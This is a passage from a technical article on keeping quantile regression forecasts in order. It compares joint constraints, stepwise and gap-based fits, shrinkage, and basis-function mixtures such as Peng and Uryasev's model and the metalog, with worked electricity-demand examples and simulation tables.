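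However, when inputs are correlated, the region can include combinations of extreme values that never occur, and a constraint that matters only there can still change the fit elsewhere. Imposing the constraints only at the observed inputs avoids this. For linear quantiles, these constraints guarantee the correct order at any weighted average of the observed inputs, but not outside that range of averages.

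If the separate fits don't cross in the region, the constrained fit is identical to them. Under standard conditions, it also has the same large-sample distribution as the separate fits. Any benefit from the constraint must therefore come in smaller samples, and Bondell and colleagues looked for it in simulations.

Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer (2024), in *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, repeated three of these designs with 500 datasets each and obtained almost identical results in the settings both papers cover. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a linear function of them plus normal noise whose standard deviation is also linear in the inputs. In the first design, four inputs each raise the standard deviation slightly. The second adds six irrelevant inputs to those four. The third has seven inputs, three of which strongly affect the spread.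 The fitted levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the root mean integrated squared error of the fitted 0.9-quantile, times 100, first for separate fits and then for constrained ones.

| Design | 50 observations | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs | 62.4, 56.5 | 43.5, 41.1 | 31.0, 30.4 |
| 10 inputs, 6 irrelevant | 94.8, 73.2 | 67.9, 54.4 | 47.2, 40.7 |
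| 7 inputs, strong effect on spread | 165.7, 137.6 | 115.2, 100.0 | 81.1, 74.0 |

The constraints help most with many inputs and few observations, when separate fits are noisiest. The improvement is smaller at the median, where the error falls from 49.3 to 44.6 with ten inputs and 100 observations. In all these designs the true quantiles are linear and in the right order, so the constraints rule out only wrong estimates. Szendrei and colleagues warn that if the functional form is wrong, strict constraints can bias the coefficients more than separate fitting does.

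### Fitting one level after another

*Stepwise multiple quantile regression estimation using non-crossing constraints* (Liu and Wu, 2009) proposes a sequential method. The forecaster fits one level, often the median, and then fits each further level so that it doesn't cross those already fitted. Each step is a small problem, but the levels fitted first constrain the later ones and are never revised.

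The three-point example shows how much the fitting order can matter. If the lower quartile is fitted first, its line remains −15 + 9x, and the best upper line that stays above it is 15 − 6x. If the upper quartile is fitted first, the result is the mirror image. The joint fit treats the levels symmetrically and gives ±(15 − 7.5x). The last column shows the change in expected pinball loss from the separate fits, summed over both levels.

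| Method | Quartiles at x = 0 | Quartiles at x = 1 | Quartiles at x = 2 | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −15 and 15 | −6 and 6 | 3 and −3 | 0 |
| Stepwise, lower first | −15 and 15 | −6 and 9 | 3 and 3 | +0.150 |
| Stepwise, upper first | −15 and 15 | −9 and 6 | −3 and −3 | +0.150 |
| Joint | −15 and 15 | −7.5 and 7.5 | 0 and 0 | +0.075 |
| Sorted | −15 and 15 | −6 and 6 | −3 and 3 | −0.300 |
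| True | −25 and 25 | −3 and 3 | −3 and 3 | |

Sorting does best here because the sorted quantiles don't have to be straight lines. In all the constrained fits, the quartiles touch at x = 2, which would put half the probability on a single value. The joint constraint also widens the interval at x = 1, where it was already too wide. A forecaster who only needs predictions therefore has little reason to prefer constraints when the linear form is badly wrong.

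*Non-crossing convex quantile regression* fits increasing, concave curves separately, without explicit constraints between levels. It penalizes their squared slopes, raising the penalty until two neighbouring curves no longer cross. In simulated datasets where unpenalized curves crossed, this was more accurate than joint constraints. With two inputs, 499 observations and the lowest noise setting, the mean squared error at level 0.95 was 0.095, compared with 0.176 for the constrained fit. Some of the difference probably comes from the general benefit of smoothing, because the constrained fit had no penalty on its slopes.

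### Modelling the gaps

A forecaster can model one quantile and the gaps between successive levels instead of constraining complete quantile curves. If every gap is nonnegative, the quantiles are in order, whichever level the forecaster starts from. For inputs that can take any nonnegative value, Liu and Wu use the condition given earlier, that neither the intercept nor any slope falls as the level rises. This is stricter than the condition of Bondell and colleagues, which allows a slope to fall from one level to the next if the intercept rises enough to compensate.

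Liu and Wu extend the idea to curves. They write each quantile as an intercept plus a weighted sum of bumps centred on the observed inputs, and require that no weight decreases as the level rises. Since the bumps are never negative, the curves can't cross anywhere. In an illustration with 40 observations and nine levels, separate fits of this kind crossed badly and were poor at levels 0.1 and 0.9, while the joint fit was visibly closer to the true lines. The condition also excludes some curves that would not have crossed.

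The gap between adjacent quantiles can also have the form exp(a + bx), which is positive for every x and so needs no constraint. The choice of starting level then matters, because the quantile at that level is a straight line and the others are not. Some neural networks similarly add nonnegative increments in their final layer.

### Non-crossing constraints as shrinkage

Constraints on crossing also pull the slopes at neighbouring levels towards each other. To see how strongly, rescale the inputs to run from −1 to 1, with mean zero. The smallest gap in the region is now g₀ minus the sum of the absolute values of all the other coefficients, so the quantiles are in order exactly when

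|g₁| + … + |g_K| ≤ g₀.

The left side is the total difference in slopes between neighbouring levels. The fused lasso limits such a total, shrinking neighbouring coefficients towards each other and setting some differences to exactly zero. Here the limit is the gap between the two quantiles at the mean input. Closely spaced levels have small gaps, so they get more shrinkage.

Szendrei and colleagues multiply the left side of the condition by a number α that the forecaster can choose. At α = 0, the condition only requires the quantiles to be in order at the mean input. Separate fits always satisfy this, so the method leaves them unchanged. At α = 1, the method is the same as Bondell and colleagues', and as α grows without limit, the lines become parallel.

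Choosing α by cross-validation, which tests each value on data left out of the fit, further reduced the error at level 0.9 in the simulations with 100 observations. The error fell from 41.1 to 33.6 in the four-input design, but only from 100.0 to 98.6 in the design where the inputs strongly affect the spread. The larger gain in the four-input design makes sense because nearly parallel lines are close to the truth there. But the slopes in that design still differ between levels, and the cross-validated fit detected only 36% of these differences, compared with 94% at α = 1. The fit that predicts best can therefore miss inputs that affect the shape of the distribution.

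Szendrei and colleagues also applied the method to household fruit and vegetable consumption in nine English regions. In seven of them, cross-validation selected α between 0.69 and 1.63, so the plain non-crossing constraint gave close to the selected amount of shrinkage.

### Constraints with large datasets

Chang's application needs 100 quantiles for about 70,000 pupils. With ten basis functions of the earlier test score, the model has 1,000 parameters, and keeping every pupil's quantiles in order adds nearly seven million constraints. Standard linear programming methods are slow at this size, so Chang uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces the constraints with penalties and adjusts the penalties until the solution satisfies the constraints.

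Chang first rounds off the kink in the pinball loss, replacing it with a quadratic curve for errors smaller than 0.05, so that a gradient-based optimizer can handle it. For each pupil and each pair of neighbouring levels, let v be the amount by which the lower quantile exceeds the upper one, plus a margin of 0.0001, or zero if this is negative. The objective is the smoothed loss plus the sum of

λv + κv²/2

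over all pupils and pairs. Each pair has its own multiplier λ, while κ is common to all. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit the model without constraints for 100 iterations.
2. Minimize the full objective over the model's parameters, holding λ and κ fixed.
3. Increase each λ by κv, so that the penalty grows where quantiles still cross.
4. If the violation hasn't fallen by at least 10%, multiply κ by 4.
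5. Repeat from step 2 until the largest v is below 0.000001.

With a fixed number of levels and basis functions, the computation needed for one evaluation grows in proportion to the number of pupils. Chang reports 10 to 70 rounds, taking 5 to 10 minutes in total on a standard server. The PyTorch library computes the gradients automatically, so the same approach can be used with neural networks, though it is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. *DP5 without DFT*, a neural network method for checking molecular structures, adds a simpler penalty to the pinball loss when a higher quantile falls below a lower one. A fixed penalty discourages crossing in training but doesn't rule it out for new inputs.

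Chang's method was less accurate than fitting the quantiles separately and then sorting them. In 20 simulated datasets of 3,000 observations, its average error was 3.56 points, compared with 1.12 for sorting. Chang calls the difference a "validity tax" and considers it small beside the measurement error of 10 to 15 points in standardized tests. But sorting also put the quantiles in the right order, so Chang's method had no advantage there to offset its larger error. The constraints are unlikely to have caused the extra error, because the true quantiles satisfy them and constrained fits should be about as accurate as separate ones in a sample of this size. Incomplete optimization seems more likely to me than any inherent loss of accuracy from keeping quantiles in order, and running the same algorithm without constraints would help to test this.

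### Between the chosen levels

After any of these repairs, the forecaster still has only a finite list of quantiles. If a newsvendor needs the 0.75-quantile, given their prices, and the list has only levels 0.5 and 0.9, they usually interpolate. On the hot evening of the electricity example, the median was 900 MWh and the 0.9-quantile 964 MWh, so a straight line between them gives 940 MWh at level 0.75. The true value is 934 MWh. Linear interpolation spreads probability evenly between the two quantiles, whereas a normal distribution has more of it near the median.

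A finer list of levels makes this error smaller, and Berrisch and Ziel describe the 99 percentiles as a popular choice. But quantiles at closely spaced levels cross more easily. Where a repair has left two quantiles equal, interpolation puts all the probability between their levels on that one value. The forecaster has to extrapolate above the highest level and below the lowest.

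## Building a conditional quantile function from basis functions

A weighted sum of basis quantile functions, each known at every level p, gives a quantile at every level, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess between chosen levels. If the basis functions never decrease in p and their weights are never negative, the sum never decreases either.

### Rules for combining quantile functions

If Q₁ and Q₂ are nondecreasing functions of p, their sum is also nondecreasing, and multiplying either one by a nonnegative number keeps it nondecreasing. Apart from conventions about its value at a jump, every nondecreasing function of p between 0 and 1 is the quantile function of some distribution, so a sum of nondecreasing functions with nonnegative weights is always a valid quantile function.

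*Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) lists further rules from Gilchrist's 2000 book. The function −Q(1 − p) is the quantile function of −Y, so it turns a long upper tail into a long lower one. The product of two positive quantile functions is also a quantile function. Applying a nondecreasing transformation to Q(p) gives the quantile function of the transformed outcome. For example, exp(Q(p)) suits an outcome that must be positive.

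Subtracting one basis function from another doesn't always give a valid quantile function. The standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal, has the quantile function L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The difference L(p) − 2z(p) falls from 0.10 at level 0.4 to −0.10 at level 0.6, so it isn't a quantile function. But L(p) − z(p) rises at every level, so it is one. Nonnegative weights are sufficient for a valid quantile function but not necessary, and requiring them excludes some useful shapes. The 0.99-quantile of L(p) − z(p) is 5.3 times its upper quartile, compared with 4.2 times for the logistic distribution and 3.4 times for the normal, so no combination of L(p) and z(p) with nonnegative weights has such heavy tails relative to its middle.

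Peng, Li and Uryasev (2023), in *Mixture Quantiles Estimated by Constrained Linear Regression*, fit weighted sums of quantile functions to samples with no input variables. When they left out the nonnegativity constraint, some weights were often negative, especially in small samples. A forecaster who allows negative weights has to check each fitted function.

### Mixing quantile functions and mixing densities

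Adding quantile functions is quite different from adding densities, the more familiar way to mix distributions. Take equal weights on N(0,1) and N(4,1), the normal distributions with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1. Mixing their quantile functions gives

½z(p) + ½(4 + z(p)) = 2 + z(p),

which is the quantile function of N(2,1), with a single peak at 2. Mixing their densities gives a distribution with peaks near 0 and 4. Its density at 2 is only about a quarter of its height at the peaks, and its standard deviation is 2.2.

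To simulate from the density mixture, we toss a coin to choose a distribution and then draw from it. For the quantile mixture, we draw a single level and average the two distributions' quantiles at that level. At level 0.9 the quantiles are 1.28 and 5.28, so the draw is 3.28. Peng and colleagues mention that Vincent averaged quantiles this way in 1912 to combine the distributions of several individuals into one.

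If tomorrow's electricity demand depends on whether a large factory runs, and the forecaster doesn't know whether it will, a density mixture is the natural description. A weighted sum of normal quantile functions can't represent this mixture, because every such sum has the form μ + σz(p) and is itself normal. To get two peaks, the forecaster needs a basis function that rises steeply over a narrow range of quantile levels. I-splines, which are smooth functions that rise from 0 to 1 over a limited range and are flat elsewhere, can do this. A large weight on an I-spline that rises around level 0.5 moves the upper half of the distribution away from the lower half and leaves little probability in between.

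Quantile weights only have to be nonnegative and don't have to add up to one like the weights in a density mixture. Doubling all the quantile weights doubles the spread of the distribution. Xu and Reich (2021), in *Bayesian Non-parametric Quantile Process Regression and Estimation of Marginal Quantile Effects*, instead build the distribution function F(y|x) from I-splines in y, with weights that depend on the inputs. Since F never decreases in y, these quantiles can't cross either, but F has to be inverted to get them.

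### Letting the weights depend on the inputs

Peng and Uryasev (2023), in *Factor Model of Mixtures*, turn a mixture of quantile functions into a regression model by making each weight a function of the inputs. They published the model in 2025 as *Nonparametric Distributional Regression via Quantile Regression*. It has the form

Q(p|x) = f₀(x) + f₁(x)Q₁(p) + … + f_I(x)Q_I(p).

The function f₀ shifts the whole distribution up or down, and each weight function fᵢ stretches or shrinks one basis quantile function Qᵢ. Peng and Uryasev mainly use splines for the weight functions. A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots, and one can write it as a weighted sum of simpler curves:

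fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼBⱼ(x).

They choose B-splines for the Bⱼ. Each is positive over a few neighbouring intervals and zero elsewhere, so fᵢ is nonnegative whenever its coefficients aᵢⱼ are. The coefficients of f₀ can have any sign. A single convex optimization fits all the coefficients by minimizing the CRPS or a weighted version of it.

The quantiles of this model can't cross. For any input x and any two levels p < r, the location f₀(x) cancels from the difference between the quantiles:

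Q(r|x) − Q(p|x) = f₁(x)[Q₁(r) − Q₁(p)] + … + f_I(x)[Q_I(r) − Q_I(p)].

Each bracket is nonnegative because the basis functions are nondecreasing, and each weight is nonnegative by construction, so the difference is nonnegative. This holds for every pair of levels, including levels not used in fitting. The joint fits of the previous section needed constraints for every pair of neighbouring levels, but here constraining the signs of the coefficients is enough.

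However, B-splines are nonnegative only within the domain on which the forecaster defines them. In the electricity example, let the domain run from 20°C to 30°C. The simplest B-splines are then the two straight lines

B₁(x) = (30 − x)/10 and B₂(x) = (x − 20)/10.

The standard deviation of demand was 20 MWh at 20°C and 50 MWh at 30°C, so the weight on z(p) is 20B₁(x) + 50B₂(x). Both coefficients are positive, but if the forecaster extends the lines B₁ and B₂ below 13.3°C, the weight turns negative and the quantiles reverse their order, as before.

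Peng and Uryasev suggest extending each weight function as a straight line beyond the domain and constraining its slope at the boundary to keep the quantiles in order. The extension stays nonnegative if the weight does not decrease outwards. In this example, the spread of demand would have to stay level or increase as the temperature fell below 20°C, which contradicts the trend in the data. Holding the weight at its boundary value is simpler, but it is also only a guess about colder evenings.

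Some weight functions are nonnegative for all inputs. Peng and Uryasev cite a time series model that Gourieroux and Jasiak published in 2008, which avoids the crossing that straight lines cause when yesterday's outcome is an input:

Q(p|x) = a₀ + a₁x + (b₀ + b₁x²)L(p),

where x is yesterday's outcome. If b₀ and b₁ are nonnegative, the quantiles stay in order whatever happened yesterday, and the forecast becomes more uncertain after an extreme day in either direction.

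### Reading the effect of an input

With one input and the normal quantile function as the only basis function, the simplest model is the four-parameter form from the first section,

Q(p|x) = a₀ + a₁x + (b₀ + b₁x)z(p).

Since z(0.5) = 0, the median is a₀ + a₁x, and a₁ is the change in the median for one more unit of x. The standard deviation is b₀ + b₁x, so b₁ is the change in the spread. One more unit of x changes the quantile at level p by

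a₁ + b₁z(p).

In the electricity example, the function is 300 + 20x + (3x − 40)z(p). Each extra degree raises the median by 20 MWh and the standard deviation by 3 MWh.

Suppose hot evenings also carry a risk of very high demand that a normal distribution misses. The forecaster can add a tail function that is zero up to level 0.75 and equals

T(p) = −ln(4(1 − p))

above it. This is the quantile function of an outcome that is zero with probability 0.75 and otherwise follows an exponential distribution. Let its weight be 3(x − 20), which is 0 at 20°C and 30 at 30°C. The table shows the quantiles at 30°C and the effect of an extra degree, both in MWh.

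| Level | Quantile, normal only | Quantile, with tail | Effect of 1°C, normal only | Effect of 1°C, with tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 836 | 836 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 900 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 964 | 992 | 23.8 | 26.6 |
| 0.99 | 1,016 | 1,113 | 27.0 | 36.6 |

The new weight changes only the upper quarter of the distribution, so the forecaster can still read the median from f₀ and the distance between the quartiles from the weight on z(p). But the mean no longer equals f₀. It is higher by a quarter of the new weight, or 7.5 MWh at 30°C. The weight on z(p) also no longer equals the standard deviation.

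Peng and Uryasev use T(p) and its mirror image for the lower tail in a model of US durable-goods prices, with separate weight functions for the body and each tail. A drawback of T(p) is that it starts abruptly at level 0.75, which makes the slope of the quantile function jump there. The density at a quantile is one divided by this slope, so at 30°C the basis function creates an artificial drop in density from 0.0064 to 0.0036 per MWh at a demand of 934 MWh.

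The nonnegativity constraint also means that the tail weight can make the upper tail longer than that of a normal distribution but not shorter. If a limit on network capacity cut off high demand, the model could at best set the tail weight to zero and reduce the weight on z(p), which would also narrow the lower half of the distribution.

Weights are also hard to interpret when two basis functions have similar shapes. Between levels 0.1 and 0.9, the logistic function L(p) is always within 4% of 1.65z(p). A model that contains both can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on these quantiles. The data would then determine the total spread well but its division between the two functions poorly, so a forecaster should interpret the quantiles rather than the separate weights.

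### What the model can approximate

With the two straight-line B-splines, the normal version of the electricity example becomes

Q(p|x) = B₁(x)[700 + 20z(p)] + B₂(x)[900 + 50z(p)].

The bracketed terms are the quantile functions at 20°C and 30°C, and the model weights each one by how close x is to its temperature. At 25°C both weights are one half, so the quantile function is 800 + 35z(p).

In this example the blend is exact because the true standard deviation is a straight line. If it were instead 20 + 0.3(x − 20)², it would have the same values at 20°C and 30°C but would be only 27.5 MWh at 25°C. The blend's standard deviation would be 7.5 MWh too high there, and its 0.9-quantile 9.6 MWh too high. With a third quantile function at 25°C, the largest error in the 0.9-quantile over the whole range would fall to 2.4 MWh. Each time the forecaster halves the spacing, the largest error falls by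 a factor of four.

This construction can approximate any conditional quantile function that changes continuously with x. One places a quantile function at each of many grid points and blends neighbouring ones with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The blend is nondecreasing in p because each quantile function in it is.

The forecaster must also represent each quantile function on the grid. The simplest I-splines are ramps that rise in a straight line from one grid level to the next and are flat elsewhere. One can match the true quantiles at all the grid levels by multiplying each ramp by the increase in the true quantile function between its two levels. These increases are never negative, so the sign constraint doesn't prevent the match.

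Using earlier results by Papp and Alizadeh, Peng and Uryasev prove that sums of products of I-splines in p and B-splines in x, with nonnegative coefficients, can approximate as closely as desired any continuous, nonnegative function of p and x that is nondecreasing in p. Here p runs from 0 to 1 inclusive, and each input lies between fixed limits. The knots must become ever denser, and the successive grids must be nested, at least in the limit. Requiring a nonnegative function does not limit the method, because one can add a constant to the outcome and subtract it afterwards.

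The restriction to bounded functions matters more. A normal distribution has no finite quantile at level 1, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example with a curved standard deviation, the error of the first blend at 25°C is 7.5z(p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The theorem also excludes quantile functions that jump, as they do when the outcome can never fall within some range of values. Finally, the theorem requires a growing set of I-splines. If the basis contains only z(p) and T(p), no weight functions will make the forecast distribution two-peaked or shorten its upper tail.

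The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of inputs. Peng and Uryasev count ten B-splines per input for cubic splines with six knots, so covering all combinations takes 100 products for two inputs and 1,000 for three. A model with a location function and three basis quantile functions then has 400 coefficients for two inputs and 4,000 for three. The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a realistic amount of data is enough to find it.

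### Models that start from the coefficients

One can also arrange the same sum by input instead of by basis quantile function. The electricity forecast becomes

Q(p|x) = [300 − 40z(p)] + [20 + 3z(p)]x,

which is a linear quantile regression whose intercept and slope are smooth functions of the level. Frumento and Bottai (2016) start from this form. They write each regression coefficient as a weighted sum of chosen functions of p, such as polynomials, and estimate the weights for all levels together. Instead of 99 separate slopes for the percentiles, a cubic polynomial needs only four numbers.

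This arrangement shows the effect of an input at each level directly, but it doesn't guarantee the order of the quantiles. In the electricity example, the intercept falls as the level rises, so the forecast is valid only at temperatures above 13.3°C, where the slope rises enough to compensate. If the inputs are never negative, the quantiles stay in order whenever every coefficient is nondecreasing in p. In other cases, one has to check that the derivative of the whole function with respect to p is never negative.

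In *Parametric estimation of non-crossing quantile functions*, Sottile and Frumento fit a conditional quantile function to simulated data, with intercept −0.79 ln(1 − p) and slope 0.12p + 0.43p² + 0.68p³. An extra unit of x raises the median by 0.25 and the 0.9-quantile by 0.95. Both coefficients increase with p, so the quantiles can't cross for x ≥ 0. They also don't cross for negative x down to −1.44. Just below that value, the quantile function starts to decrease near p = 0.59.

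A formula makes this check easier. Checking only a list of levels can miss a problem. Sottile and Frumento point out that the 0.90-quantile can lie above the 0.901-quantile but below the 0.91-quantile, so the percentiles appear to be in the right order.

Smooth coefficients also make crossing much rarer. In their main simulation, Sottile and Frumento used five nonnegative inputs and modeled each coefficient as a fifth-degree polynomial in p. With 300 observations, separate regressions at the 99 percentiles produced crossed quantiles for 99% of the observations, and the coefficient-function model did so for 11%. With 600 observations, the figures were 96% and 3%. Even then, 89% of the simulated datasets had at least one crossing under the coefficient-function model. Sottile and Frumento removed the remaining crossings by adding a penalty for any range of quantile levels over which the fitted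 quantile function decreases.

Sottile and Frumento also report the bias and variance of each method's predictions when all five inputs equal 1. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the following mean squared errors with 300 observations.

| Method | Level 0.9 | Level 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Coefficient functions | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Coefficient functions with penalty | 0.18 | 0.37 |
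| Normal distribution with varying mean and spread | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The normal model's quantiles cannot cross, but it is the least accurate of the four models because the true distribution is not normal. Polynomial coefficients reduce the error at level 0.9. At level 0.975, they have lower variance than separate regressions but larger bias, and the two effects roughly cancel without the penalty.

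The penalty applies only at the inputs in the data. Sottile and Frumento fitted the model to daily minimum temperatures at Kandalaksha in Arctic Russia from 1912 to 2018, using splines for the season and the long-term trend. Quantiles crossed on 45% of the days with separate regressions, on 2.9% with coefficient functions, and on none once they added the penalty. They then extrapolated the trend to 2035. The three quantiles they give for that year are in order, but the penalty does not guarantee this for dates after 2018. Frumento's *qrcm* (2026), the R package for these models, therefore includes a function that checks for crossing as well as an option to remove it.

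Peng and Uryasev's model avoids the check by restricting the coefficients. When the model's terms are grouped by B-spline, each B-spline's coefficient is a constant plus a nonnegative combination of nondecreasing functions of the level, so it can't fall as the level rises. The model uses the B-splines as inputs in place of x, and because they are never negative, the predicted quantile can't fall either.

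### Bernstein polynomials

Reich, Fuentes and Dunson (2009), in *Bayesian spatial quantile regression*, guarantee the order of the quantiles while keeping them linear in the inputs. They build each coefficient from Bernstein polynomials, which for degree M are

Bₘ(p) = C(M, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵐ,

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from M. If the weights on these polynomials never decrease from one m to the next, their sum never decreases in p. This is because its derivative is a sum of the increases in the weights, each multiplied by a nonnegative function.

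When there are inputs, each increase is a linear function of them, d₀ + d₁x₁ + … + d_Kx_K. Reich and colleagues rescale the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and impose on each increase the condition that Bondell and colleagues imposed on the gap between neighbouring quantiles. Applying this condition to the weights of Bernstein polynomials keeps the quantiles in order at every level, not just at the chosen ones. As with splines, the guarantee holds only while every input stays within its range.

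Reich and colleagues developed the model for ozone in the eastern United States. The US air-quality standard depends on the fourth-highest day of the year, roughly the 0.99-quantile, and the weather can affect high-ozone days differently from ordinary ones. But a Bernstein polynomial is finite at levels 0 and 1, so for given inputs the fitted distribution has a fixed minimum and maximum. Peng and Uryasev warn that bounded basis functions can severely understate the risk of extreme outcomes. To avoid this problem, *Smooth Density Spatial Quantile Regression* (Brantley, Fuentes and colleagues, 2021) uses I-splines only for the centre of the distribution and attaches Pareto tails, which have no upper limit.

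### The metalog

Decision analysts often need a distribution that matches a few quantiles supplied by an expert. A popular choice is the metalog, which Keelin introduced in 2016. With three terms, its quantile function is

a₁ + a₂L(p) + a₃(p − 0.5)L(p),

and analysts add further terms for more complicated shapes. SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) lists its advantages: ordinary least squares is enough to fit it, simulation is easy, and with enough terms it can have several peaks. In this basic form it has no inputs.

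A metalog is not always a valid quantile function. Its term (p − 0.5)L(p) is zero at the median and rises towards both ends, so it is not a quantile function, and giving it a nonnegative weight does not ensure that the metalog is valid. With a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 2, the metalog is 2pL(p), which falls from −0.09 at level 0.01 to −0.55 at level 0.2. A three-term metalog is valid if a₂ is positive and the absolute value of a₃ is at most about 1.67 times a₂. With more terms, analysts generally have to check numerically that the fitted function never decreases.

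*The QFlex Distribution* proposes an alternative that uses only nondecreasing basis functions, built from powers of exponential and uniform quantile functions, so nonnegative coefficients are enough to keep the quantiles in order. In a comparison on about 3,500 distributions with widely varying skewness and tails, QFlex generally matched or exceeded the metalog's accuracy at moderate numbers of terms. But with nonnegative coefficients it always has a single peak, so an analyst who expects two peaks must allow some negative coefficients and check in another way that the quantiles stay in order.

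## Fitting the whole function as one convex problem

A sum of basis quantile functions with spline weights is linear in its coefficients, so a forecaster can fit all of them in one optimization that has no false minima. Write Q(p|x, a) for the model with coefficients a, and ρₚ for the pinball loss at level p. Given n observations, Peng and Uryasev choose a to minimize

∫ w(p) · (1/n) Σᵢ ρₚ(Q(p|xᵢ, a), yᵢ) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

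The level weights w(p) are nonnegative and integrate to one. All coefficients must be nonnegative except those of the location function, which can have any sign.

### Why the problem is convex

Because the model is linear in a, averaging two sets of coefficients averages their predictions at every quantile level and input. The pinball loss is convex in the prediction, so the loss from the averaged coefficients is at most the average of the two original losses. This inequality still holds after summing over observations and levels with nonnegative weights, and the averaged coefficients satisfy the sign constraints if both original sets do. Any local minimum is therefore global, and the minimum loss doesn't depend on where the solver starts. Several sets of coefficients can still give this minimum loss, particularly when two basis functions have similar shapes.

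Even without the sign constraints, the set of coefficients for which the quantile function never decreases is convex, because each pair of levels at each input gives one linear inequality. There are infinitely many of these inequalities. The sign constraints replace them with one per coefficient, but they also exclude some valid shapes.

### A grid of levels gives a linear program

Peng and Uryasev replace the integral with a weighted sum over M levels, so each observation contributes one pinball term per level. Splitting every residual into a positive and a negative part turns the problem into a linear program, as it does for a single quantile regression. With 1,000 observations and 12 levels, there are 12,000 pinball terms, so the program has 12,000 equations. Its variables are the 24,000 residual parts and the coefficients, which number 400 in the earlier example with two inputs and three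 basis quantile functions.

Most of the entries in this program are zero, and solvers exploit this sparsity. At any value of one input, only four cubic B-splines are positive. With two inputs, at most 16 of the 100 products are therefore nonzero for a given observation, and each equation involves at most 64 of the 400 coefficients.

The grid only has to be fine enough to distinguish the basis functions. A constant and three basis functions need at least four levels, and at least one must exceed 0.75, because the upper-tail function T(p) is zero up to that point and the data couldn't otherwise determine its weight. The basis functions supply the quantiles between the grid levels. Chang's 100 quantiles for 70,000 pupils required seven million pinball terms as well as the constraints on crossing. A basis model fitted at 12 levels would need 840,000 terms and would still return all 100 quantiles.

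Some penalties on the coefficients keep the problem convex. Penalizing their absolute size leaves it a linear program, and penalizing squared differences between neighbouring spline coefficients makes it a quadratic program, which is also routine to solve. Peng and colleagues also allow a cap on the number of nonzero weights in their model without inputs. The cap helps choose basis functions, but the solver must then search over subsets of them, and that part of the problem is not convex.

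### Level weights and the CRPS

Since the CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels, uniform weights make the objective half the average CRPS. With no basis quantile functions, the model predicts the same value q at every level, so the integrated loss is |y − q|/2 and the method reduces to median regression with splines.

Unequal weights let the forecaster emphasize part of the distribution. If the model contains the true conditional quantile function, the true coefficients minimize the expected loss at every level, so the weights affect only the precision of the estimates. If it doesn't, the weights also affect where the fitted function has larger errors. Suppose the outcome follows the standard logistic distribution, and the forecaster fits σz(p), the quantile function of a normal distribution with mean zero. The table compares uniform weights with the ones that Peng and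 Uryasev chose for consumer prices. They used levels 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95 and 0.99, with weight 20 on the two outermost levels, 10 on the next two and 1 on the other eight.

| | Fitted σ | 0.75-quantile | 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic outcome (true values) | | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Normal fit, uniform weights | 1.70 | 1.15 | 3.95 |
| Normal fit, tail weights | 1.86 | 1.26 | 4.33 |

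The tail weights cut the error at level 0.99 by more than half but triple it at level 0.75. Their effect is milder than their size suggests because pinball losses are small at extreme levels. The four outer levels have 88% of the weight but would account for only 54% of the expected loss if the outcome were normally distributed and the forecast were correct.

### Many quantile regressions with linked coefficients

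At any one grid level pₘ, the model is an ordinary spline quantile regression, Σⱼ λⱼₘBⱼ(x), whose coefficients are

λⱼₘ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼQᵢ(pₘ).

Peng and Uryasev use this to show that their problem is the same as fitting M quantile regressions together, with the coefficients constrained to satisfy these equations. With 12 levels and 100 B-spline products, the linked problem has 400 free coefficients, compared with 1,200 for separate fits.

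In the electricity example, with only z(p) as a basis function, the median line is 300 + 20x and the 0.9-quantile line is about 249 + 23.8x. These two lines determine all the others. The 0.99-quantile line, for instance, has to be 207 + 27.0x, even if it fits the hottest evenings in the data poorly. Observations near the middle of the distribution therefore help to estimate its tails, where data are scarce. But if the basis functions have the wrong shape, errors at one quantile level spread to others.

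Peng and Uryasev describe a two-step method that runs the separate regressions first and then solves for a. This works if the separately fitted coefficients satisfy the equations and the sign constraints, but when there are more levels than basis functions, noise will almost always prevent them from satisfying the equations.

### What breaks the convexity

The argument fails as soon as the prediction stops being linear in the unknowns. Peng and Uryasev include the ARCH model, which Engle introduced in 1982 for volatile time series, among their examples:

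Q(p|x) = z(p)√(a + bx²),

where x is yesterday's outcome. Above the median, z(p) is positive and the predicted quantile is a concave function of a and b. When the outcome lies below that quantile, the loss is 1 − p times the overshoot, so it is concave too. A forecaster can still minimize the same objective, but the solver may stop at a local minimum. The Gourieroux and Jasiak model of the previous section avoids this by putting a + bx² outside the square root.

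A shape parameter inside a basis function, such as the one that sets how heavy a Pareto tail is, has the same effect. This can be avoided by including several tail functions with different fixed shapes and estimating their weights. The positions of spline knots also enter nonlinearly. Peng and Uryasev suggest placing many knots and penalizing rough coefficients, so the knot positions can stay fixed. If a neural network supplies the weight functions, the problem is convex only in the last layer's parameters, with the earlier layers held fixed.

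Multiplying unknowns together can also make the problem non-convex. Suppose the prediction is uv, the outcome is 1 and the loss is the absolute error. The (u, v) pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give zero loss, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), predicts about 1.56, which gives a loss of about 0.56.

### Fewer coefficients through tensor factors

Peng and Uryasev accept such products in exchange for a much smaller model. With ten B-splines per input and three basis quantile functions, six inputs would require four million coefficients. One can arrange these coefficients in a multidimensional array, or tensor, and approximate it by a sum of R simple terms, a technique known as canonical polyadic decomposition. The quantile function becomes

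Q(p|x) = Σᵣ gᵣ(p) hᵣ₁(x₁) hᵣ₂(x₂) … hᵣ_K(x_K),

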